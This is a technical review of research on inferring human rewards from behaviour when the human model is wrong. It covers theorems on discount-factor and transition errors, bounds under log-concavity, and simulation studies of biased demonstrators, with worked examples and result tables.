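If R₁ and R₂ are a distance D apart, at least one of the two terms on the right must be D/2 or more, so the estimate is off by at least D/2 for at least one of the two possible true rewards. This holds for every f, so the ambiguity of the real process limits how accurate any observer can be, whichever human model it uses.

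This ambiguity is harmless if we judge the reward with the same discount factor the person uses, because rewards that differ by shaping then have distance zero. But if the two factors differ, D can be arbitrarily close to 1, so the error can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, or larger.

The hiker at the fork shows how this happens. With γ = 0.9, her trail is worth 9 and the exit 8.2, so she takes the trail 69% of the time, whether its two stages give her 0 and 10 or 4.5 and 5. An observer assumes β = 1, which is right, and γ = 0.8, which is wrong. He also uses 0.8 to evaluate plans. With this discount factor, the trail is worth

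0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 under the first reward

4.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.5 under the second reward

The exit is better under the first reward, and the trail is better under the second. The observer sees only that she takes the trail 69% of the time, so whichever reward is true, he infers that the trail is worth 0.8 more than the exit. If the first reward is true, he sends her on the trail even though the exit is better by his own standard.

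These two rewards differ by a potential of 5 at the hut between the stages, and a larger potential makes the disagreement larger. With Φ = 500, the first stage gains 450 and the second loses 500, so the stage rewards are 450 and −490. The hiker still takes the trail 69% of the time, because the trail is still worth 450 − 0.9 × 490 = 9. At γ = 0.8, however, it is worth 450 − 0.8 × 490 = 58, 50 more than under the original reward. With Φ = −500 and the same γ, it is worth −42.

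In general, the gap is Φ multiplied by the difference between the two discount factors. If the observer had assumed 0.899 instead of 0.8, a potential of 50,000 would again produce a gap of 50. The theorem can therefore apply to arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor, because it doesn't limit the size of the rewards.

### Where the error appears

The problem remains if the observer wrongly uses a discount factor of 0.8 to infer the hiker's reward but then evaluates plans with her own factor of 0.9. Stage rewards of 0 and 11.25 fit her behaviour under his human model, because 0.8 × 11.25 = 9, but stage rewards of 400 and −488.75 fit equally well. At γ = 0.9, the trail is worth about 10.1 under the first pair and −39.9 under the second. He has no evidence for choosing between them, and under the second she should take the exit.

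The proof covers both situations, because if the person's discount factor differs from the one the observer assumes, the discount factor used to judge the reward must differ from at least one of them.

The same mistake therefore appears in different terms of the three-term inequality, depending on which discount factor we use to judge the reward. If the observer uses his own, 0.8, the rewards he could infer all agree, and the error is misspecification, the distance from those rewards to the true one. If he uses the hiker's, 0.9, the rewards he could infer disagree, so the error includes ambiguity. Either way, shaping that would be harmless with the correct discount factor turns a small error in the human model into a large error in the reward.

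### A slightly wrong picture of the environment

Errors in the transition function work in the same way, with redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate use the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands on the square to the right or on one of the two squares diagonally next to that, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for all three results. Another could give −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to move right:

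(1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1

If the rewards for moving left have the opposite signs and all other rewards are zero, the agent behaves the same way under both rewards. But on a non-slippery grid, trying to move right always moves the agent in that direction, so the first reward favours moving right and the second favours moving left. An observer who believes the grid is not slippery infers the first reward in both cases.

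A slightly slippery grid is enough. If each diagonal has a probability of 1%, a reward of 99 for landing on either diagonal and −1 for landing straight ahead gives an average of 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1.

These results could still apply to a more realistic model of human psychology. The theorem about transition functions applies to every human model whose predictions do not change under redistribution, including any based on optimal Q-values. The theorem about discount factors applies to every model whose predictions do not change under shaping. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because reinforcement learning researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a policy.

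### Small differences in behaviour

A human model can also be nearly right by predicting nearly the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate call g a *δ-perturbation* of f if the two differ but, for every reward, the policies they produce are at most δ apart. They proved that an observer can limit the error to ε under all such perturbations if and only if f *separates* rewards, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. Here too, f must be able to produce every policy that g can.

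To see why separation is necessary, suppose that R₁ and R₂ are far apart but that f gives them policies within δ of each other. Let g be the same as f except that it swaps the two policies. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, but an observer who assumes f will infer R₂ when watching someone who has reward R₁ and behaves according to g.

No continuous human model separates rewards in this way, for any δ above zero and any ε below 1. This includes the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models. The proof uses pairs of opposite rewards that are very close to zero. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A over B 50.5% of the time if she values A at 0.02 more than B, and 49.5% of the time if she values it at 0.02 less. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 1, the maximum, because they rank the options in opposite orders. But a change of one percentage point in her behaviour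 would make the observer mistake one reward for the other.

A finite sample also perturbs the policy, because the observer sees only an estimate of how often she picks A. After 10,000 choices, this estimate has a standard error of half a percentage point, which is too large to tell 50.5% from 49.5% reliably. A million choices would be enough, but not if the options differed by only 0.0002, and no number of choices is enough for every possible reward.

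More data eventually make sampling error too small to reverse the inferred preference of anyone who is not completely indifferent, but they do not correct for a habit such as favouring the option listed first. If listing B first lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 0.04, a person who slightly prefers A and would otherwise choose it 50.5% of the time will choose it 49.5% of the time, however long the observer watches.

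These errors matter little if β really is 1, because someone who values A at only 0.02 units more than B loses almost nothing if she gets B. But if β is 0.01, the same behaviour comes from someone who values A at 2 units more than B and chooses almost at random, so she loses 2 units if she gets B.

### How much weight the worst cases deserve

All these negative results concern guarantees. They prove that some combination of a true reward and an inferred reward leads to a large error, but not that such combinations are common. The examples with a gap of 50 need an unusual hiker, who gains 450 units on one stage and loses 490 on the next, although the whole trail is worth only 9 to her.

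Skalse and Abate consider this objection in an appendix. They first ask whether it would help if the learning program favoured some of the rewards that fit the data. It makes no difference if the observer needs exactly the right order or the right best policies. If he measures distance, the program could always choose a reward in the middle of the set that fits the data, but this at most halves the worst error. If the set contains rewards a distance of 1 apart, an error of 0.5 is still possible.

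They also argue that assumptions about the true reward alone would not help with a wrong discount factor or transition function, because every reward has a distant rival that leads to the same behaviour. This is convincing when the observer might infer the rival, as when he assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and then judges plans by 0.9, but less so when he uses his own discount factor throughout. Under the Boltzmann model, all the rewards he could infer then lead him to the same advice, so the size of his error depends on which reward is true. Suppose the hiker's stage rewards are 0 and 10 and he assumes γ = 0.89. Judged with that discount factor, the trail is worth 0.7 more than the exit, and he infers 0.8. His error is small, and it would be smaller at 0.899. For any fixed true reward that gives her some preference between policies, the error shrinks to zero as his discount factor approaches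 hers. When the two factors are close, the error is large only if the true reward contains very large amounts that nearly cancel out.

Restricting both the true reward and the inferred reward can rule out the competing reward functions that the proofs depend on, just as it can reduce ambiguity when the human model is right. The theorem about discount factors does not apply if both functions give reward on only one kind of step, and Skalse and Abate suggest that the theorem about transition functions may not apply if both depend only on the state and the action.

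But this second restriction still allows some rivals, because shaping can be averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate mention such combinations without applying them to this case. Suppose a path reaches the hut with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends with no further reward, and γ = 0.9. Adding 0.9 × 0.8 × 500 = 360 to the reward for taking the path, and subtracting 500 from the reward for the next stage, leaves the hiker's behaviour unchanged. Both changes depend only on the state and the action. But if the probability is 0.9, the subtraction lowers the path's value by 0.9 × 0.9 × 500 = 405 on average, while the addition is still 360, so the path loses 45 units of value. To rule out such rivals, the observer would also have to limit the size of the rewards.

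Restricting the set of rewards does little to extend the list of errors that leave the full order of policies correct. On a restricted set, a Boltzmann model with the wrong transition function recovers the full order only if, for every reward in the set, the mistake affects behaviour exactly as a change in β would, which would rarely be true.

For perturbations, the observer would have to remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, then exclude rewards close to zero. Skalse and Abate proved that requiring every reward to have a fixed length is not enough, because shaping can add length without adding any preference. For example, rewards of 1,000.02 for A and 1,000 for B represent the same slight preference as 0.02 and 0.

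He would also need a maximum, because if a person almost never errs, her choices reveal little about how she values the options she likes less. With β = 1, someone with rewards of 20, 10 and 0 for A, B and C picks A about 99.995% of the time. Someone with rewards of 20, 0 and 10 picks A just as often, although the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.5.

Skalse and Abate also describe how a guarantee could hold with high probability instead of in the worst case. Suppose the true reward has at least a 95% probability of belonging to some set of likely rewards, and the program always returns a member of this set if one fits the data. If the human model is robust on the set, the inferred reward has at least a 95% probability of being good enough. The set might contain all rewards below some level of complexity, or all rewards that are zero for most steps. The guarantee depends on whether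 people's real preferences belong to the set.

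## When a small modelling error causes only a small reward error

Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct human model can still lead to a badly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues also proved a negative result, but they found conditions under which the error in the reward shrinks along with the error in the human model.

A list of numbers θ describes the reward. One of them might be the value of reaching a certain place. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under his model of the person. The error in the reward is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the same reward.

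### A person designed to mislead the observer

The warning concerns a fixed record of choices from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any such record and any human model, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every possible reward, but whose inferred reward is far from her true one. Each recorded action is the one she was most likely to take. According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of its largest possible value. The construction guarantees only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range can be off by at most half the range, but a quarter is still a large error.

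In one example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). If θ is close to 1, the reward is roughly a, so she likes high numbers. If θ is close to 0, the reward is roughly 1 − a, so she likes low ones. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees a single choice, say 0.99. This choice is about 2.7 times as probable if θ is close to 1 as if it is close to 0, so he infers that she likes high numbers.

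In fact she likes low numbers, but she is about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval around 0.99. If the interval is narrow enough, she still picks from it only once in 10,000 choices, and the divergence between her behaviour and the model is about 0.002.

The observer errs because his record is unlucky. The other 9,999 choices look like those of an ordinary person who prefers low numbers, and a few thousand of them would show him that θ is low. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it puts the quirk exactly where the data are, and they think it unlikely in practice. Skalse and Abate's warnings hold even with unlimited data, so they are harder to dismiss on this ground.

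### A limit on the reward error

The hopeful result requires *strong log-concavity*. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some number c above zero. For a single parameter, this means that for every state s, action a and pair of values θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + (slope at θ) × (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)(θ′ − θ)²

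Such a curve has no flat stretches and no second peak, so once raising θ has started to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. In an example from Hong and colleagues, making chocolate more rewarding for someone who already prefers it to vanilla should never lead her to prefer vanilla.

They also describe a case where the condition fails. A person in the middle of a three-by-three grid can go up, which is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is her best move only if θ is at most 4 or at least 6. An observer who sees her go up can't tell which of these two ranges θ is in, and a slight change in the data could move his estimate from one to the other.

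Under strong log-concavity, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average covers only the states the person visits when acting on her true reward, so a human model can be badly wrong about states she never visits without weakening the bound. But the divergence is infinite if she ever does something to which the model assigns zero probability, so the bound is no help to an observer who assumes she acts optimally and then sees her make a mistake.

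With unlimited data, the proof is short. Each θ has a loss, which is the average negative log probability that the human model assigns to the person's actions under that θ.

1. The observer's estimate has the lowest loss. Because of the curvature, a θ at distance x from the estimate has a loss at least (c/2)x² higher.
2. No prediction can have a lower average loss than the true probabilities. At the true θ, the human model's loss exceeds this minimum by exactly the divergence D, so it is at most D above the loss of the estimate.

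Together, these give the bound (c/2)x² ≤ D. Hong and colleagues also assume log-concavity for the person's real behaviour, but this argument requires only the curvature of the human model. The observer can check that curvature but not the divergence, because the divergence depends on the true reward.

The bound does not cover error from limited data. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would recover the true reward from the recorded behaviour, which is rarely true when the record is short. Their proof for limited data also treats one term as a divergence even though it can be negative, so the result for unlimited data is more reliable.

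The hiker at the fork is an example. Her trail gives nothing until the summit, the exit gives 8.2, and her discount factor is 0.9. The observer wrongly assumes 0.89 and only has to infer the summit reward θ, which is really 10. She takes the trail 69% of the time, from which he infers that the trail is worth 9 to her. He then solves 0.89 × θ = 9 and gets 10.11. If he had assumed 0.899, he would have gotten 10.01.

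If he knows that θ is between 8 and 12, c is about 0.056 at the fork, and the divergence is about 0.0011. The bound on the squared error is then about 0.04, so the error is at most 0.2. The actual error is 0.11. If θ could be as high as 20, the bound on the error would rise from 0.2 to more than 6, because someone with such a high reward would almost always take the trail and her choices would hardly depend on θ. With no upper limit on θ, c would be zero and there would be no bound.

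### Wrong beliefs and wrong discount factors

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two particular mistakes. They assume maximum causal entropy with α = 1, n actions in each state, and rewards between −M and M. If the person has false beliefs about where her actions lead, then

D ≤ 2nM / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here Δ adds up the differences between her transition probabilities and the ones in the human model, for the state and action where the total is largest. If she expects a move to fail 20% of the time and the observer's model has 30%, Δ is 0.2. If her discount factor is γ₁ and he assumes γ₂, then

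D ≤ 2nM / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) × |γ₁ − γ₂|

Both limits shrink to zero with the mistake, but they are too loose to guarantee anything useful. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the limit is

2 × 4 × 1 / (0.01 × 0.05) × 0.04 = 640

This limit applies only to the divergence, which the observer still has to multiply by 2/c. The limit is also higher than any possible divergence. In this setting, the soft Q-values of two actions can differ by at most 200, which keeps the divergence below about 201 whatever the person does. With discount factors near 0.99, the limit would fall to 0.1 only if the two discount factors agreed to within about a millionth. For false beliefs with Δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 16,000.

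Most of the slack comes from these two formulas, not from the main theorem. For the hiker, with two actions, a maximum reward of 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the formula gives an upper bound of 36 on the divergence, but the actual divergence is 0.0011.

### Why the two theories reach opposite conclusions

Hong and colleagues' bounds are compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on tiny errors in the discount factor, because the two theories allow different rewards and measure the error differently.

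The hiker's observer did well because he knew that the first stage of the trail gave her no reward. Suppose he has to infer the rewards for both stages, x and y. Under his human model, her behaviour depends only on x + 0.89y. He can add 89 to x and subtract 100 from y without changing any prediction, so the log-probability of her choices is flat in that direction. Then c is zero and 2/c is infinite, so the theorem no longer limits the error. Changing the rewards in this way is potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate use to prove that small modelling errors can cause large reward errors.

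Strong log-concavity also rules out every other ambiguity. Suppose two different values of θ predicted the same behaviour, so that each action had the same probability at both. A curve that bends downwards is higher halfway between two points of equal height than at either of them. Every action would therefore be more probable halfway between the two values, and the probabilities there would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate question, but their positive theorem depends on there being none.

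As written, the condition requires even more, because it must hold in each state separately. At the square, the commuter's choice between two equally good streets gives no information about how she feels about changing trains, so that state alone would violate the condition. This problem is easier to fix, because the proof needs the curvature only on average over the states she visits.

The limit on the divergence also rises with the size of the rewards. Skalse and Abate allow the hiker's potential at the hut to be 50,000, which makes M about 50,000 and raises the limit in proportion. The formula for discount factors therefore permits the huge errors in their examples.

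A slightly wrong discount factor therefore causes only a small reward error if the observer has to infer one number of moderate size, as in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, but it can cause a large error if every step may have its own reward. Prior beliefs about the reward prevent this only if they are correct. If the hiker gets 4.5 from the first stage and 5 from the second, she still takes the trail 69% of the time. An observer who is sure that the first stage gives her nothing will infer 10.11 for the summit, about twice the true value, and he can never discover the mistake from her choices at the fork.

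### Whether a small distance means a small mistake

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because rewards with similar parameters can rank the options in opposite orders. If the survey respondent prefers B by 0.05 and the observer infers that she prefers A by 0.05, the parameter error is only 0.1, but the STARC distance is 1.

As long as β is known, the small number is the better guide, since she loses only 0.05 units if she is given A. More generally, if the inferred reward is within x of the true one at every step, a person who follows the best policy for the inferred reward loses at most 2x/(1 − γ), whatever the transition probabilities are. STARC measures the loss relative to the most she could lose, so a mistake about a trivial choice scores as a complete failure.

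Hong and colleagues chose the distance between parameters because people may use a learned reward in environments they did not know in advance, some of which amplify small disagreements. Under the limit of 2x/(1 − γ), an error of 0.1 per step can reduce the total discounted reward by up to 20 units when γ = 0.99. They also acknowledge that a small change in the parameters may cause a large change in the rewards, in which case even this limit doesn't help. They mention a similar split in Bayesian statistics, where Owhadi and colleagues showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk found that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

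Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and object that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether to expect it in typical cases. For one-step Boltzmann-rational choices, the condition holds if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the weights are limited in size, and the options differ enough to tell the weights apart. Over several steps it is less certain to hold, because a Q-value depends on the best of several continuations, as in the three-by-three grid.

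As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, Hong and colleagues recognise these limitations. They suspect that weaker assumptions would give similar bounds. They also warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could unknowingly make a disastrous inference.

### Bounds on several errors at once

Hong and colleagues describe their message as optimistic, but *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites them alongside Skalse and Abate as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the human model is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that future work study reward error and ambiguity together, perhaps by grouping equivalent rewards. Some later papers combine two sources of error.

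*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers reward learning with an inexact model of the environment and limited data. The learning system cannot see the true state, so it uses beliefs about the state. A single bound covers both the bias from these beliefs and the statistical error. With suitable tuning, the bias shrinks with the square root of the average belief error, so reducing that error to a hundredth reduces the bias to a tenth. The proof again depends on a curvature condition, here strong convexity of the loss. The modelling error is also in the environment model, not in the model of how people choose.

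*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) accepts that several rewards may fit, and bounds the error caused by limited data and by stopping the computation early.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers ambiguity together with false beliefs. In one example, a person evaluates blocks of computer code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Her feedback may then fit several rewards. In a variant, an observer can still infer from her feedback how much she values each outcome, but only because the observer knows exactly what she believes about the code she misread.

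## Experiments that compare wrong human models with limited data

Theorems can bound the error in a learned reward, but to measure the actual error, an experimenter has to know the person's true reward. Participants could report what they want, or the experimenter could infer it from their behaviour, but both methods depend on a human model, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give this reason for simulating people instead, and most other researchers have also used simulated people.

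### When a wrong model is worse than no data

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which an optimal planner uses to work out the value V of each state:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

Changing one part of the equation produces a person with a particular bias:

| Part of the equation | Biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control over chance |
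| Reward R | Fear of losses, insensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding present and future rewards | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | A low γ, planning only a few steps ahead, hyperbolic discounting |

These simulated people acted in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which makes 64 possible combinations. The records of behaviour were 3, 15 or 30 steps long. The program applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of the error came from approximate calculation.

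They measured the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gives to the true reward. A program that ignores the record and treats all 64 rewards as equally likely has a log loss of log 64, or 4.16. A program that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.91.

When the program assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 for people who had other biases, it did much worse than with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the record. The choice of human model mattered far more than which bias the person had.

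In the survey with the order effect, having a record of answers can be worse than having no record. Suppose the observer knows that the respondent prefers either A or B by 0.5, and considers both equally likely. She prefers B, but A always comes first, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of her choosing A. If her answers match her long-run frequencies, the log losses are as follows.

| Number of choices | Observer who allows for the order effect | Observer who ignores it |
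|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 23 |

When the observer has the correct model of the human, ten choices leave considerable doubt about the reward and a hundred leave almost none. An observer with the wrong model would have done better to keep his initial beliefs than to learn from the choices.

Chan and colleagues give an example with a larger reward at the top of a grid and a smaller one at the bottom. A person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom because the top is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one.

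Some of the damage may come from the choice of β = 10, because a high β gives mistakes a low probability. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this parameter in grids where the colour of a square determines its reward. Their program chose among 1,000 possible rewards using five pieces of feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons. To estimate β, they first gave the simulated person four known rewards to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each.

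When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated β led to much lower regret than the common default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. With a high β, a single mistake can almost rule out the person's true reward. If someone mistakenly picks an option worth 2 units less than the best one, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−2β) under the human model with her true reward, which is 13.5% for β = 1 but only 0.005% for β = 5.

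A wrong β still leaves policies in the correct order when data are unlimited and the inferred reward can have any scale, but it can cause serious errors when there are only five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of possible rewards. Ghosal and colleagues also found that estimating β helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulation and with real participants. A Boltzmann model with a well-chosen β may therefore do less damage than the one Chan and colleagues used.

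### Biases that reveal more than rational choices

Chan and colleagues also gave the program the correct model of each bias. With enough data, the program inferred the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, at some strength of every bias except loss aversion. The advantage grew with the length of the record. At 30 steps, optimists were the most informative, followed by people who misjudged their control over chance and people with Boltzmann noise.

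The reason is that biased choices, like the hiker's occasional exits, can change with the reward in cases where rational choices stay the same. In one grid, a rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer square is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1, so her route reveals its value.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a driver wanted to move into a lane between two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about maintaining speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and told the program the correct number.

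| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |
| No data | 1.386 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four rewards, so the program learned almost nothing from watching them. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same, except that those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the front car.

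These figures measure ambiguity under a correct human model, so they do not show how much a wrong model harms reward learning. The simulated drivers also made no random errors, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a noise distribution before they could apply Bayes' rule.

They repeated the test with a standard program that returns a single best reward. Its search started at the true reward, which made the task easier. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true rewards was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for horizons of 3, 5 and 7, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Planning with the estimates earned 94%, 98% and 86% of the best possible return, so the most accurate estimate did not produce the best driving. Driving straight ahead at constant speed earns 0% on this scale.

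### Whether an approximate model is enough

In another test, Chan and colleagues had their program assume the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, it still did much better than a program that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A program that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than the Boltzmann one. This was true when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the program assumed a low discount factor, and when the person had the low discount factor and the program assumed the fixed number of steps. However, the program needed a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

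This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst cases for a wrong discount factor. But those cases require very large rewards that nearly cancel, and a list of 64 modest rewards contains no rewards like that.

Hong and colleagues tested their bound under similarly favourable conditions. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could walk to a distant goal worth an unknown amount θ or to a nearer square worth 1. Lava could trap her on the way, and 30% of her moves went in a direction she had not chosen. She either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily, but the program assumed she did neither. The researchers computed her behaviour exactly instead of sampling it, so limited data caused no error. The error in the program's estimate of θ grew with her bias, but a small difference between her behaviour and the human model never produced a large error.

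The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people from their own laboratory and institute playing Lunar Lander. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled games and used this imitator in place of the human player. Their human model mixed a near-optimal player with the imitator. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the imitator's share rose.

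This is the best evidence in the study that better models of real behaviour lead to better rewards, because the researchers knew where the pad was. But they improved the human model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to match. A psychologist who corrects one bias but overlooks another may not improve the model as steadily. Pooling the ten players also hides the differences between them.

### Learning the bias from examples

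Instead of choosing a human model, researchers can learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* simulates twelve kinds of people in random grids with seven squares that give positive or negative reward. Six of them choose without random noise: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two who misjudge how reliably their moves will work. The other six have the same traits with Boltzmann noise added.

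The researchers used a neural network as the human model. In one method, they trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards to learn how a person turns rewards into behaviour, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 other policies. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person, and also tried an exact planning calculation suited to an optimal person. Each score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

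| Simulated person | Exact calculation, assuming optimality | Network, assuming optimality | Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | Network that learned the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naïve hyperbolic | 96.1 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Boltzmann noise only | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naïve hyperbolic with noise | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
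| Average of all twelve | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 |

The researchers conclude that learning the bias helps, but that using an approximate planner loses much more than this gains. For an optimal person, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the network that learned the bias scored 86.9%. The exact calculation also scored higher than this network for every biased person who chose without noise, although its human model was wrong for all of them.

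With noisy people, the result is usually reversed. The exact calculation scored 8.7% for someone whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, because a planner that doesn't allow for mistakes counts every slip as a preference. Averaged over all twelve people, learning the bias gained 9.8 percentage points over the better of the two fixed assumptions. That is close to the 11.2 points the approximate planner lost with an optimal person, so "dwarfs" is too strong for the averages.

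A second method had no known rewards. It started by assuming that people are close to optimal, then adjusted the human model and the rewards together, and scored 86.4% on average. Without that starting assumption, its score fell to 2.6%. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem would lead us to expect this drop.

*Supervised Reward Inference* suggests that the approximate planner was a weakness of the method. Its program learns to infer rewards from behaviour without modelling how the person plans. After training on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, it scored close to the maximum for all twelve simulated people.

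The researchers also varied the amount of training data while keeping the behaviour systematically wrong. In their hardest set of demonstrations, a robot arm circled around a position that was not the goal. They measured how much of the distance to the true goal another arm covered after training on the inferred reward:

| Task | 80 training tasks, 100 labelled states each | 1,280 training tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | True reward |
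|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Programs that imitated the demonstrations scored zero or less on both tasks. More data did reduce the harm from misleading behaviour here, because each training task came with its true reward. When the rewards are known, an error in the human model becomes an error from limited data. The program also relies on new demonstrators making the same kinds of mistakes as the demonstrators in the training data.

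Ambiguity still limited the program. It did much better when the demonstrations were wrong in a consistent way, so that each goal produced a different behaviour, than when they were mostly random.

### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

The human model also includes the set of options that the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she has not noticed the cheaper one. If she is modelled as having compared the two, the robot infers that she likes flashy packaging.

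They tested such errors in four gridworlds with lava. A simulated person took the best route on her list of options, and the program inferred her preferences about lava and long walks from this one demonstration, once using her list and once using a wrong list. Regret was the value lost by using the wrong list, so it could be negative if the wrong list happened to help.

| The program's list | Where the best route appeared | Average regret |
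|---|---|---|
| Left out some of her options | On both lists | 0.04 |
| Added options she did not have | On both lists | −0.04 |
| Did both | On both lists | −0.001 |
| Added options she did not have | Only on the program's list | 0.23 |
| Did both | Only on the program's list | 2.06 |

If the best route is on both lists, the person takes it whichever list is really hers. Swapping the lists then turns a harmful mistake into a helpful one of the same size, so random mistakes of this kind cancel out on average. The program was overconfident when its list was too short and underconfident when it was too long.

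The worst results came when the person did not know the best route and the program's list of routes left out some that she knew. Suppose she knows only two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. The program's list includes her route but not the worse one, and every other route on it is shorter and crosses less lava. She seems to have picked the worst route on the list, so the program infers that she likes lava and long walks. The largest regret in this group was 24.7.

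That average of 2.06 is uncertain. Each group had only 24 trials, and the median regret was zero in every group. The standard deviation in the worst group was 6.4, which gives a standard error of about 1.3, so a few extreme cases account for most of the average.

Freedman and colleagues drew most of the lists at random, but they also tested one realistic mistake. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square labelled "goal", while the program's model of her also included routes that avoided both that square and the lava. This false assumption produced a regret of 0.67.

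### Varying the data and the human model together

Most of these designs cannot show whether a wrong human model matters more than limited data, because they hold at least one of the two fixed.

| Study | Amount of data | Ambiguity | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 3 to 30 steps with a correct model | Changes with the bias | Correct, wrong type or wrong strength |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Five pieces of feedback | Changes with the kind of feedback | Wrong β, systematic biases |
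| Hong and colleagues | Unlimited in the gridworlds | Assumed absent | Varied in small steps |
| *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* | 8,000 policies | Not varied separately | Assumed or learned |
| *Supervised Reward Inference* | Varied | Changes with the demonstrations | Replaced by known rewards |
| Freedman and colleagues | One demonstration | Not varied separately | Wrong set of options |

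Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a direct comparison. They study an observer who has N recorded actions of an optimal person with discount factor γ₀, but who uses a lower discount factor γ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value he loses by following the best policy for his inferred reward and γ̂ is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ̂)² × √( log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ( (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂) )

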